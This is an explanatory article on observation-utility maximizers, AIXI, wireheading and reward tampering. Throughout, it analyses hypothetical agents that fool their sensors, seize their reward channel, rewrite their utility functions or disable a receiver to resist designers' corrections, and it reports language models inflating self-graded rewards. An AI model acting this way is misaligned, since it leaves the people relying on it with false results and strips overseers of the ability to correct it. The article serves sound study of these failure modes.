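# Observation-Utility Maximizers and Utility Functions over World Models

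## Why would an agent that maximizes reward seize its reward channel?

An observation-utility maximizer is a theoretical design for an artificial agent, proposed by Daniel Dewey in 2011 as an alternative to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Dewey's agent instead has a utility function, an internal rule that scores each possible course of events, and it takes the action with the highest expected score. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) followed with a related design that computes the score from what the agent has learned about the hidden state of the world. Both designs respond to a problem with reward, which has to reach the agent by some physical route. An agent that is good enough at getting reward may get more of it by taking control of that route than by doing its task.

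*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, traces the question behind reinforcement learning to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson wondered how to assign two untested treatments to a succession of patients so as to cure the most. Choosing a treatment is the action, a cured patient is the reward, and at the start nobody knows how the action affects the reward. People who apply this to AI hope that if they reward an agent only when it does what they want, the behaviour that earns the most reward will be the behaviour they want.

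### Actions, observations and beliefs

In the standard model, an agent and an environment take turns. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) sets out a version in which the agent emits an action, the environment returns an input, and the next cycle starts. For a robot, the action might be a motor command and the input a camera image. The full sequence of actions and inputs so far is the interaction history. The agent has no other evidence about the environment, because it never sees the environment's inner workings.

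So the agent has to guess which environment it is in. It starts with many candidates, each a complete rule for which inputs follow which actions, and assigns each a probability. These starting probabilities are the prior. When a candidate predicts an input incorrectly, the agent discards it and divides its probability among the remaining candidates.

The agent values an action by multiplying the probability of each input it might receive in response by the value of the best action it could then take, and adding up the results. It values those later actions the same way, step by step, until the end of the planning period. The agent then takes the action with the highest total.

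### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced the idealized case in 2000 under the name AIXI (AI plus the Greek letter xi, his symbol for the prior). Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its simplest version in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

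The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter q stands for a candidate environment, written as a computer program, and U is a universal computer that runs it. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that, when fed the actions a₁ to aₘ, output exactly the observations o and rewards r. Since that sequence includes the past, the condition excludes any program that got the past wrong. Each remaining program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. A 10-bit program weighs about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one, so the formula strongly favors simple explanations.

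AIXI maximizes the quantity in square brackets, which is the sum of the rewards from the present cycle k to the last cycle m. To the left of the brackets, sums and maxima alternate. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each "max" represents the assumption that the agent will then choose its best action given what was returned. The "arg max" at the far left gives the action to take now.

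No computer can run AIXI. Hutter calls it "limit-computable", meaning that a program could approach the right answer over unlimited time. He claims that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as getting the highest expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments with more weight on simpler ones. Researchers still use AIXI as a model of capable agents. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) defend that use by arguing that large neural networks also show a bias towards simple explanations, which AIXI idealizes.

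### The reward is part of what the agent observes

In the formula, each observation o arrives with a reward r. Hutter splits the agent's input into a regular part and a reward because, he says, people will eventually be the environment and will want to dictate what counts as good. But the bracket contains only the rewards received, not the state of affairs they were supposed to reflect, so a reward of 1 counts the same whether a satisfied owner or a short circuit sent it. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) accept as a limit of the theory that AIXI models only agents that maximize an external reward signal.

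In an example made for this report, a robot faces a dirty room. It can try to clean the room, which succeeds with probability 0.8, or it can tape a picture of a clean room over its camera. The camera reads either "clean" or "dirty", and without the tape it is always correct. With the tape on, it always reads "clean" and the room stays dirty. The robot gets a reward of 1 for the reading "clean" and 0 for "dirty".

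| Action | Chance of the reading "clean" | Chance that the room ends up clean | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tape the picture over the camera | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A reward maximizer values taping at 1 and cleaning at 0.8, so it tapes. Adjusting the size of the reward does not help. With a reward of 100 for "clean", the values are 100 and 80. A one-point penalty for "dirty" makes matters worse, because it lowers the value of cleaning to 0.6 and leaves taping at 1. Even a better robot that cleans successfully 99 times in 100 prefers taping, since it values cleaning at 0.99.

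Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove the general version. Their agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on its observations. They assume that one manipulating action is available in every state and always yields an expected reward of 1, while no honest action yields more than some fixed amount below 1. Manipulation then beats honest work in every state, however heavily the agent discounts the future. The margin is at least 1 minus that fixed amount, or 0.2 for the robot. The short proof follows almost directly from the assumptions, and it covers an agent that already has a perfect manipulation available and correctly understands what it does.

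### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers a learning agent that must find out whether it can manipulate its reward channel. The paper imagines a "delusion box" that sits between the environment and the agent's inputs. Part of each action is a small program, which the box applies to whatever the environment sends before passing the result to the agent. At first the program leaves everything unchanged, but the agent can replace it with another, including one that sets the reward to 1 in every cycle.

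Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and the agent leaves it alone. Values here are averages per cycle, so they lie between 0 and 1.

- Using the box is worth at least P × 1. If the box is real the agent gets 1, and if it is not, the argument counts the attempt as worth nothing.
- Leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1. The second term assumes that, in a world without the box, honest work would earn a perfect reward.

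The agent expects more reward from using the box when P > P × r + (1 − P), or equivalently P > 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward for honest work. This threshold is one half when r is 0, two thirds when r is 0.5, and about 0.91 when r is 0.9. It reaches 1 only when r is 1, in which case the agent has nothing to gain from the box.

Both estimates are biased against using the box, which is why Ring and Orseau write that the agent uses it "no later than" this point. For example, suppose the robot is unsure whether the tape will work, and a failed attempt leaves the reading at "dirty". Taping is then worth exactly its probability of working, so it is better than cleaning once that probability exceeds 0.8. The formula with r = 0.8 gives a higher threshold of 0.83.

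Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and they avoid the words theorem and proof. Hibbard also remarks that the arguments are not complete proofs, though he accepts the conclusion and builds on it. (Ring and Orseau argue that an agent pursuing a goal defined over its observations would use the box too.)

The largest assumption, stated in a footnote, is that the agent has already explored enough for P to be as high as the argument needs. But Ebtekar and Cohen point out that AIXI explores only as far as its prior makes exploring look worthwhile, so it may stop too early. An AIXI that never tried the box might, out of ignorance, keep working honestly forever.

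*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a reason to expect a capable agent to look for ways to seize its reward channel. Suppose a machine displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads that number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit all the agent's experience equally well: reward follows the number on the machine, or reward follows the number the camera sees. The agent can easily test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, which fits only the second hypothesis. Likewise, the robot cannot tell "I get reward for a clean room" from "I get reward for the reading" until something, such as the tape, makes the two differ. However, the argument requires the agent to consider both hypotheses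 and find the test worthwhile, which, in the words of The Conversation piece, "may start to feel like a lot of assumptions".

### Wireheading

This behaviour is usually called wireheading, which means obtaining a high score by interfering with the scoring or its inputs instead of achieving the intended outcome. The word comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected to eat. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses the word for shortcutting the reward sensor, whereas *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses it for tampering with the program that computes the reward. The definition above covers both, since both corrupt the reward channel, the physical path that computes the reward and delivers it to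 the agent.

Wireheading differs from the more familiar failure in which the reward system works as designed but rewards the wrong thing. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, so it learns to drive in circles. Its sensors are accurate, and it hasn't tampered with its reward. A better-written reward would fix that robot but not the robot with the tape, because the tape would affect any reward computed from the camera's reading. Africa and Ting classify wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, the general term for exploiting flaws in a reward, but they too argue that it needs a different remedy.

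In 2003 Hutter allowed that AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback", but he expected it to resist, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking was unlikely to help its long-term survival. In 2012 he repeated the guess ("likely no") and referred the reader to Ring and Orseau. They address the survival argument in the second half of their paper, where the environment can overwrite the agent's code and so in effect kill it. In a simplified case, the code can change only into that of a simpleton that sets its own reward to 0, and the best policy for a reward learner is the same as for an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. The box can fix the reward at 1 and let the rest of the observation through, so the agent still sees threats coming. On this account, the risk of death makes the agent careful about its safety but gives it no reason to go back to the task. Ring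 and Orseau's position seems stronger than Hutter's, although it rests on a special case and on a box that, unlike the robot's tape, leaves the agent able to see.

Experiments with trained systems are few and small. Africa and Ting trained two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, and in one condition each model's grade for its own answer was its reward. On one-sentence news summaries, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when an outside grader set the reward. Part of the gap between reward and accuracy was overconfidence. In a third condition, where the models graded themselves but the grade had no effect on reward, grades on summaries still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Africa and Ting also gave the models control of the reward channel,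 so the result is not evidence that a model would find such a channel on its own.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports that small agents able to top up their own satisfaction signal ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task undone, even though solving the task was the optimal policy at every setting checked. With a modest penalty for topping up, they returned to the task. These agents differ from those in the arguments of Ring and Orseau and of Cohen and colleagues, which seize the channel because doing so yields the most reward.

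## How does an observation-utility maximizer choose its actions?

An observation-utility maximizer considers the same possible futures as a reward maximizer and assigns them probabilities in the same way, but it scores them differently. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) turns a reward maximizer into an observation-utility maximizer by changing one term in a simplified AIXI formula. He starts from I. J. Good's theory of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine more capable than people keeps improving itself. Dewey argues that how well human values fare afterward would depend on the machine's goals.

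### Agents made of physical parts

In the standard model, the agent is a mathematical function from interaction histories to actions, so nothing in the environment can damage it.

A real agent has no such protection, so Dewey introduces the agent implementation, a physical structure that computes the agent's function as long as nothing interferes with it. In each cycle, the structure runs the function on its stored history, outputs an action and records the next observation. For the robot in the dirty room, the implementation is a computer, some memory, an arm and a camera, and the robot can reach most of these with its arm. Dewey also takes the environment to be the real world, so designers can build parts of it as they like, but they can't stipulate that the reward channel always works.

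Dewey then objects that reinforcement learning can give such a machine only one final goal (something it pursues for its own sake), namely reward. The reward formula counts only rewards, so two futures with equal rewards tie, even if the room is clean in one and on fire in the other. Designers can make a clean room a means to reward, but the agent will then clean only as long as cleaning is the best means it knows of.

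### Replacing the sum of rewards

Here are Dewey's two rules, with the letters changed to match the AIXI formula given earlier:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Reward maximizer:}\quad & a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{h} \,(r_k + \cdots + r_m)\; P(h \mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\\
\text{Observation-utility maximizer:}\quad & a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{h} \;U(h)\; P(h \mid h_{<k}\,a_k)
\end{aligned}$$

The letter h is a complete interaction history, from the first cycle to the last cycle m, and h with subscript "<k" is the part that has already happened. P is the probability the agent gives to a complete history if it takes action aₖ now. Both agents weight each complete history's score by its probability and take the action with the highest total.

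Unlike the AIXI formula, Dewey's version maximizes only over the present action, and P covers the agent's later actions as well as its later observations. The agent therefore predicts what it will do later instead of assuming it will act well. This suits a machine that might be altered in the meantime. Dewey doesn't say where P comes from, and his formulas define a good decision without giving a procedure for finding one.

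U can depend on anything in the history, including the agent's own actions. It can also depend only on the rewards. If the designer sets U(h) equal to rₖ + … + rₘ, the agent is a reward maximizer. Reward maximizers are therefore one kind of observation-utility maximizer, so the new formula does not by itself prevent wireheading. It lets the designer specify a goal other than reward, but whether this prevents wireheading depends on the U the designer chooses.

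### What a properly designed U has to do

Dewey credits the idea to Nick Hay, who wrote it up in a 2007 dissertation. Hay (2005), in *Optimal Agents*, an earlier talk, had already laid out the main parts. People want some variable in the world to take certain values, and Hay calls this variable the effect. It might be the temperature of a room over time, or the state of the universe for the next T years. A utility function u scores each possible effect e. But the agent has only its history to go on, so it also needs P(e | h), the probability of each effect given that history. The score of a history is then an average:

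$$U(h) = \sum_{e} u(e)\, P(e \mid h)$$

In Hay's toy example, a robot looks for pets, and finding a turtle is worth 10 while finding a spider is worth −10. With these values, a history that leaves the robot 60% sure it has found a turtle and 40% sure it has found a spider scores 6 − 4 = 2.

Dewey puts both parts inside U. In his account, a "properly-designed" U uses all the information in the history to work out how probable each real outcome is, then averages the utilities of those outcomes. It has to allow for sensors that may be unreliable, infer distant events from local observations, and distinguish any two outcomes that people value differently. These are demanding requirements for one function, and Dewey gives no example of a U that meets them.

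Hay illustrates this requirement with examples. In one, the world is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and the agent observes only part of the grid. Its utility is the number of gliders (small moving patterns) on the whole grid, so it must infer the state of the cells it can't observe. In another, a thermostat loses utility for every degree by which the room differs from the set temperature, and Hay assumes for simplicity that the room's temperature equals the thermometer reading. The assumption is harmless in his example because the agent can only turn a heater on or off. If the agent could also warm the thermometer directly, the same assumption would give it a reason to do that and let the room freeze.

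Hay also noticed a more serious difficulty than either example suggests. An agent can check its predictions of its next observation in every cycle and learn from its errors. It usually cannot check its inferences about the effect, because it has no direct access to the effect. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem only because the effect is the reward, which is part of the observation. An agent can therefore correct P from experience, but it may never correct the part of U that determines whether a reading is trustworthy.

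### The robot and the tape

The robot's choice between cleaning the room and taping its camera gives three possible histories. The table shows how each history scores under reward, under a properly designed U, and under a careless U that treats every camera reading as accurate.

| | Probability, given the action | Reward | Properly designed U | U that trusts the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cleans, reading is "clean" | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
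| Robot cleans, reading is "dirty" | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot tapes, reading is "clean" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected score of cleaning | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected score of taping | | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the properly designed U, the robot still predicts with certainty that the camera will read "clean" if it tapes a picture over it. But U assigns that history a utility of 0, because the history includes the taping, a reading taken through a picture is no evidence about the room, and nobody has cleaned. So the robot cleans the room instead.

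The last column uses the same formula and reproduces the old behaviour. In intermediate cases, U assigns probability q to a clean room given a history that includes taping. Taping is then worth q, and the robot tapes if q is above 0.8. U can therefore overestimate taping somewhat without causing the robot to tape. But the robot compares all its options and takes the one with the highest score, so if there are ten ways to fool the camera and U badly overestimates one of them, the robot will use that one.

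### Rewriting U, falsifying memories, tampering with sensors

Dewey claims that his agent will not rewrite its utility function, falsify its memories or tamper with its sensors. He argues for this in a few sentences but gives no proof.

The claim about rewriting has the best support. Suppose the robot could replace U with a function that gives every history a 1. It would then have no reason to clean, and the room would stay dirty. But the robot chooses before the swap, so it scores that future with its current U, which gives it 0. This is current-utility evaluation, and it follows from the formula, which contains no other utility function. It doesn't require a good U, since the robot that trusts its camera would also turn down the swap and use the tape.

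Dewey is right to say only that a rewrite is "not likely" to maximize U. If a neighbour offered to clean the room in exchange for the robot accepting new software, accepting might maximize U. The argument also holds only if P correctly predicts that a robot with different software will behave differently. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) treats the question formally.

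Dewey makes a similar argument about memories. If the robot tapes the camera and then erases its record of having done so, its later self has only "clean" readings. The present U still gives the whole sequence, including the taping and erasing, a score of 0. This works if h means what actually happens, but not if h means whatever is in memory at the end, because the erasure then removes the only evidence against the readings. The formula's single symbol for the history doesn't distinguish these two meanings, and a builder who applied U to the stored log would give the agent a reason to edit it.

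Dewey calls the case of the sensors "slightly trickier". He argues that evidence of tampering will appear in the history, so U will discount the affected observations. But this depends almost entirely on the design of U rather than on the formula, as the last column of the table shows. The evidence may also be hard to interpret, because a robot's history contains motor commands and camera images, not descriptions of what the robot did. U has to detect from a series of arm movements that a picture now hangs in front of the lens.

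### Using a function and mentioning it

In *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017), the alignment researcher Abram Demski compares the difference between the two kinds of agent to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is in France" uses the word Paris, while "'Paris' has five letters" only mentions it.

In Demski's description, both agents contain the same box, which calculates utility from sense data. The reinforcement learner learns to predict the box's output and plans to make it large, so altering the box is a good plan if it would increase the output. The observation-utility maximizer instead uses the box to evaluate the futures it is considering. It uses the current box even for futures in which the box has been altered, and the current box assigns no extra utility to the alteration.

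In Demski's phrase, the reinforcement learner maximizes "the function in the utility module", meaning whatever function is in the module later on, so it can succeed by putting an easier function there. The observation-utility maximizer maximizes the function that is in the module now. For the robot, installing a function that always returns 1 is worth 1 if it is a reinforcement learner and 0 if it is an observation-utility maximizer. Demski regards this as only the easy part of the wireheading problem.

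### The dispute over the draft

In a longer draft of his paper, which was circulating in April 2011, Dewey called the design an "O-maximizer" and argued in an appendix that ultraintelligent reward maximizers behave badly. Several readers replied that an O-maximizer was effectively a reward maximizer, so the appendix's argument applied to it too.

In a Usenet thread that Tyler (2011) started, also titled *Learning What to Value*, Curt Welch argued that the wirehead problem is "always on the table". Any real O-maximizer needs hardware to calculate its expected value, he reasoned, so it can be seen as two machines, one that does the calculation and another that picks actions to maximize the result. A clever enough agent will realize that it could modify the calculating machine, and Welch thought it made no difference whether that machine counts as part of the agent or part of the environment.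 He also complained that Dewey had merely renamed the function that the designer has to supply.

Tyler agreed with about half of this. He expected such systems to wirehead unless their builders took special care, but he thought that moving the calculation inside the agent made a difference because the designer can then write the goal in directly, while a reward learner has to infer it from rewards. In his example, an agent has tried actions D and E twice each, receiving a reward of 1 each time for D and 3 each time for E. A reward maximizer would most likely choose E next, but a designer can write a utility function that makes the agent choose D regardless of past rewards.

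Bill Hibbard stated the objection algebraically. If the last reward equals the expected utility of the complete history and every earlier reward is zero, the rewards sum to U(h), so the two formulas pick the same actions. Whatever the appendix established about reward maximizers should then hold for O-maximizers.

Dewey replied that in the reward framework a reward is part of an observation and comes from the environment, so one cannot set a reward equal to some expression and call the result a reward maximizer. He told Welch that an agent may well be able to alter its utility function but would still need a motive to do so, and asked how the alteration would lead to futures that score highly under its current function.

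Dewey was right about the algebra. If the robot tapes its camera, Hibbard's definition makes the reward 0, because U assigns 0 to that history, but the reward that arrives through the taped camera is 1. The two numbers agree only while the reward channel works as intended, and the argument about wireheading concerns what happens when it doesn't. An engineer could build a device that calculates U and sends the result to the agent as a reward, but the agent could then attack the device, which would make Hibbard's equation false.

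Welch was right that U has to run on hardware and that an agent might be able to change it. But his conclusion assumes that the part of the agent that chooses actions tries to maximize whatever the part that calculates value outputs, a reading Demski later distinguished. Such an agent is easy to build, perhaps easier than Dewey's. If the part that chooses actions learns by trial and error from the other part's output, the design is reinforcement learning, even if its builder calls it something else. Whether systems trained this way maximize reward is a separate question. Dewey's protection applies only to an agent that uses U to evaluate its predicted futures before it acts.

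The critics' stronger point was that the label rules out very little. According to the draft, any agent can be written as an O-maximizer. The utility function only has to assign 1 to every history in which the actions are the ones the agent would have taken, and 0 to the rest. This works for a robot that tapes over cameras as well as for one that cleans. Tyler reasonably took the passage to mean that O-maximizers don't necessarily behave like reward maximizers, but it also means that they don't necessarily behave any better. He also asked how anyone would tell a system to maximize temperature rather than its perception of temperature. Dewey conceded that his account of wireheading had not convinced people and needed strengthening. When Hibbard published his own design, he attributed the trouble with reinforcement learners to utility functions defined in terms of observations, and proposed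 defining them over the learned model of the environment instead.

### The value learner

Dewey's title refers to a further design, the value learner, for designers who cannot write down the right U in advance. They give the agent a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule, P(U | h), for how strongly a given history supports each one. The agent scores a history by the weighted average over the candidates, Σ U(h) P(U | h), and otherwise chooses as before. *Value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to its owner, who is either at home or at work. Suppose the two are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out where the owner is lowers the score by 0.1. Flying straight to either place is worth 0.5, and finding out first is worth 0.9, because by the end of that history the evidence favours one candidate and the drone has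 satisfied it. A drone that scored the same future with its current 50/50 weights would see no benefit in finding out. According to the same essay, the weighted average is itself a function of the history, so a value learner is still an observation-utility maximizer, with a more complicated U. The agent can't wirehead by physically changing the rule, but if the evidence comes from people, it may gain by influencing them, and the essay suggests asking whether it would press a button that rewrote human brains. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, reports a full solution to this kind of manipulation for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, though he warns that the requirements may be too restrictive. Everitt and Hutter later proposed an agent that treats the reward signal itself as evidence about which utility function is correct.

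## Will the agent keep its utility function or rewrite it?

Dewey argued informally that an agent that scores futures with its present utility function has no reason to replace it. Hibbard proved a version of this claim in 2012, and Everitt and colleagues proved a stronger one in 2016. On their account, the agent keeps its utility function if it can predict how a rewrite would change its later behaviour and judges that behaviour by its current function. This is a problem when its designers want to change the function, because the agent still has a reason to keep it.

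### Hibbard's Proposition 4

Hibbard lets the agent replace its own program at every step. The program is a policy π, a rule that takes the interaction history and returns both an action and the policy to use from then on. An agent that never changes itself returns its own policy every time. The value of running π from history h is

$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', h a') \quad\text{where } \langle a', \pi' \rangle = \pi(h)$$

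Here u(h) is the utility of the current step, a′ and π′ are the action and the policy that π selects, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The agent values a history that ends in an action by averaging over the observations that might follow.

The definition uses the same u at every step, whichever policy is running, so the agent always evaluates outcomes with its current utility function. A new program affects the value only through the actions it takes.

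Hibbard's agent, π*, always selects the pair of action and policy with the highest value. Proposition 4 states that the policy it selects is always π*, and the proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching to another policy π′ were worth strictly more than staying with π*. Values are averages over the next observation, so π′ would have to be worth more than π* after at least one observation. Both policies get the same utility for that step, so the advantage would have to come from the action and policy that π′ selects next. But π* selects the best available pair by definition, so π′ cannot select a better one. The agent gains nothing by switching policies because it will have the same options later and will rank them by the same measure.

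The proposition has three assumptions:

- The discount γ is constant. Under other kinds of discounting, an agent's ranking of two future outcomes can change as they get closer, which could give it a reason to tie its later self's hands.
- The environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. This rules out a neighbour who pays the robot to install new software, as well as a fault that corrupts the software it has.
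- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. If changing and staying are worth the same, it stays. Hibbard finds this reasonable, since a change takes effort.

The proof doesn't depend on how u is computed, and Hibbard remarks that it is not specific to model-based utility functions. It therefore protects a bad utility function as firmly as a good one. (It does not stop the agent from improving its predictions, which Hibbard treats separately because the agent learns them from its past.)

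### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt and colleagues consider agents that evaluate self-modification in other ways. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. They deliberately overstate what a real machine could do by letting the agent make any such change at any time. Beliefs and utilities depend only on what happens in the world, not on any record of self-modification, so tampering never lowers utility directly.

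The paper defines three value functions. In simplified notation, with h′ for the history after the next observation and E for the average over observations, they are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & Q(h,a) = E\big[\,u_{\text{new}}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,\big]\\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad & Q(h,a) = E\big[\,u_{\text{now}}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,\big]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & Q(h,a) = E\big[\,u_{\text{now}}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(h')\,\big]
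\end{aligned}$$

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that if it installs a new policy, that policy will choose its later actions.

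Suppose that, just before its one chance to clean, the robot in the dirty room can rewrite U to return 1, and that it would sit idle after doing so.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects its later actions to come from | Value of leaving U alone and cleaning | Value of rewriting U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have | Its present policy | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ignorant | The utility function it has now | Its present policy | 0.8 | 0.8 |
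| Realistic | The utility function it has now | The policy it will have | 0.8 | 0 |

The hedonistic robot rewrites U. The ignorant robot expects to clean the room whether or not it rewrites U, so it is indifferent and might do either. The realistic robot foresees that rewriting U would leave it idle in a dirty room, so it keeps U.

### What the theorems prove

By the theorem about hedonistic agents, always installing the function "return 1" is an optimal policy. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so no future can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. This policy gets the maximum after every history. It would still do so if the agent correctly predicted that its later actions would change.

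The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves such as "Knight F3" and receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility is the latest reward. The designers want it to look for good moves, but the interface has a bug, and the agent discovers a command that sets its own utility function to return 1. After that, its only remaining goal is to make sure nobody changes the function back. Everitt and colleagues worry most about this motive, because an agent that cares only about surviving to keep getting high scores could be hard to stop. They also allow for milder cases in which the agent doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down.

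By the theorem, two policies have the same value for an ignorant agent if they take the same actions in the world and differ only in how they modify the agent. The agent doesn't seek to harm itself, but it has no reason to avoid doing so. It might damage its own circuits while pursuing another goal, as a Mars rover might by driving into a rock. According to the paper, designers typically produce such agents when they treat the agent as separate from its environment, as the standard model does.

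The theorem about realistic agents is reassuring because it shows that if the first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy the agent later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. If an optimal policy installed a successor that would act badly after some possible observation, the expected value of its present action would be lower, because the agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero. The agent would then have had a better option, so the policy would not have been optimal.

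A realistic chess agent that finds the bug therefore leaves its utility function alone, because it predicts that rewriting the function would make its later self play worse chess. It might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened, because its utility function just returns the reward it receives, and the theorem covers changes to the function but not to its inputs.

Everitt and colleagues say their result is stronger than Hibbard's. Hibbard proves that *an* optimal policy exists that never modifies itself, and his tie-breaking rule makes the agent follow it. With that rule, even the ignorant robot would leave U alone, since both its options are worth 0.8. Proposition 4 therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that understands the danger of changing U from one that leaves it alone only because of a tie. The 2016 theorem shows that *all* optimal policies of a realistic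 agent are essentially non-modifying. This guarantee is more valuable for safety because it holds however the agent breaks ties.

The word "essentially" allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the program faster. It would also allow the robot's rewrite if the altered robot were somehow certain to keep cleaning just as well.

The result covers only the histories that the agent's own choices produce, so a successor might act badly in situations that the agent should never reach. The model also assumes that the agent already knows which of its actions will modify it and how. A real machine would have to learn this, possibly by making the mistake once, and the paper leaves that case to later work. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent does well by its original utility function. The theorem is useful mainly because it identifies the two conditions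 a designer has to meet. The agent must score possible futures with its present utility function, which the hedonistic agent fails to do, and predict the effects of changing that function, which the ignorant agent fails to do.

### Optimizing the current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* carries the idea over to agents whose reward comes from a program that somebody can change. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t and Θ_t the reward function installed at that time. An agent choosing an action at time k can add up future rewards in two ways:

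$$\text{Standard:}\;\; \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{Current reward function:}\;\; \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Installing an easier function raises the first total but does not by itself raise the second. This is Demski's contrast between the two kinds of agent, written in different notation. The paper credits this design to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for his Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

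Scoring with the current function still leaves open what the agent should assume about its own later behaviour. If people update the reward function, the agent may pursue one goal today and another tomorrow. The paper distinguishes agents that account for such changes when they plan from agents that ignore them. An agent that ignores them plans as if its current goal will guide all its later actions, even though it will follow the new goal after an update.

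A small grid world shows how much this choice matters. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but they mistakenly installed a reward function that rewards rocks. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1 by stepping on one of two tiles.

| Optimal agent | What it does |
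|---|---|
| Standard reward learner | Makes both rewards positive, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current reward function and plans for later changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds |

The agent that plans for changes to its utility function is the realistic agent of 2016, and it protects that function even if it is mistaken. The agent that ignores such changes evaluates futures as the ignorant agent did. Its indifference looked like a defect in 2016 because the agent might damage itself by accident, but here it lets the user correct the agent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* recommends neither agent and treats the choice as depending on whether protection from accidents matters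 more than letting the user make changes.

The claims about both agents hold only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions and scores states of the world, not reward functions. For the agent that plans for changes, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen next. These conditions can fail in ordinary situations, such as when an agent changes its goal to convince others that it will cooperate, or tampers with it to learn something from the user's reaction. The paper acknowledges that the conditions won't fully hold in many settings.

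### Resistance to correction

The rock collector in the grid world illustrates the main drawback of goal preservation. In 2015, Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" for an agent that does not resist correction by the people in charge of it. Everitt and colleagues state that a realistic agent is not corrigible, because it will resist if its designers specified its first utility function wrongly and want to change it.

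Suppose the robot's U has a flaw that lets a room count as clean even if the robot has thrown out its owner's papers. The designers plan to send a better U by radio. The robot expects a score of 0.8 by its present U if it keeps that function, and 0.1 if it accepts the new one. Disabling the radio receiver takes time, which lowers the 0.8 to 0.75. The robot therefore disables the receiver, and would do so as long as this lowered the score by less than 0.7. It needs no malice or desire to survive to do this, because the calculation that stops it from setting U to 1 also stops it from accepting a correction. Both changes would lead to futures that score badly by its present U.

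The designers want the agent to protect U from accidents and from the agent itself, but not from changes the designers make. The realistic value function does not distinguish between these sources of change.

Everitt and colleagues mention two related problems. The first is that if an agent learns values through changes to its utility function, a realistic version will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Dewey's value learner avoids this because its learning rule is part of the fixed function that it preserves, but for the same reason it would resist a correction to the rule. The second problem is that exploring usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring, even if its beliefs about the world are wrong.

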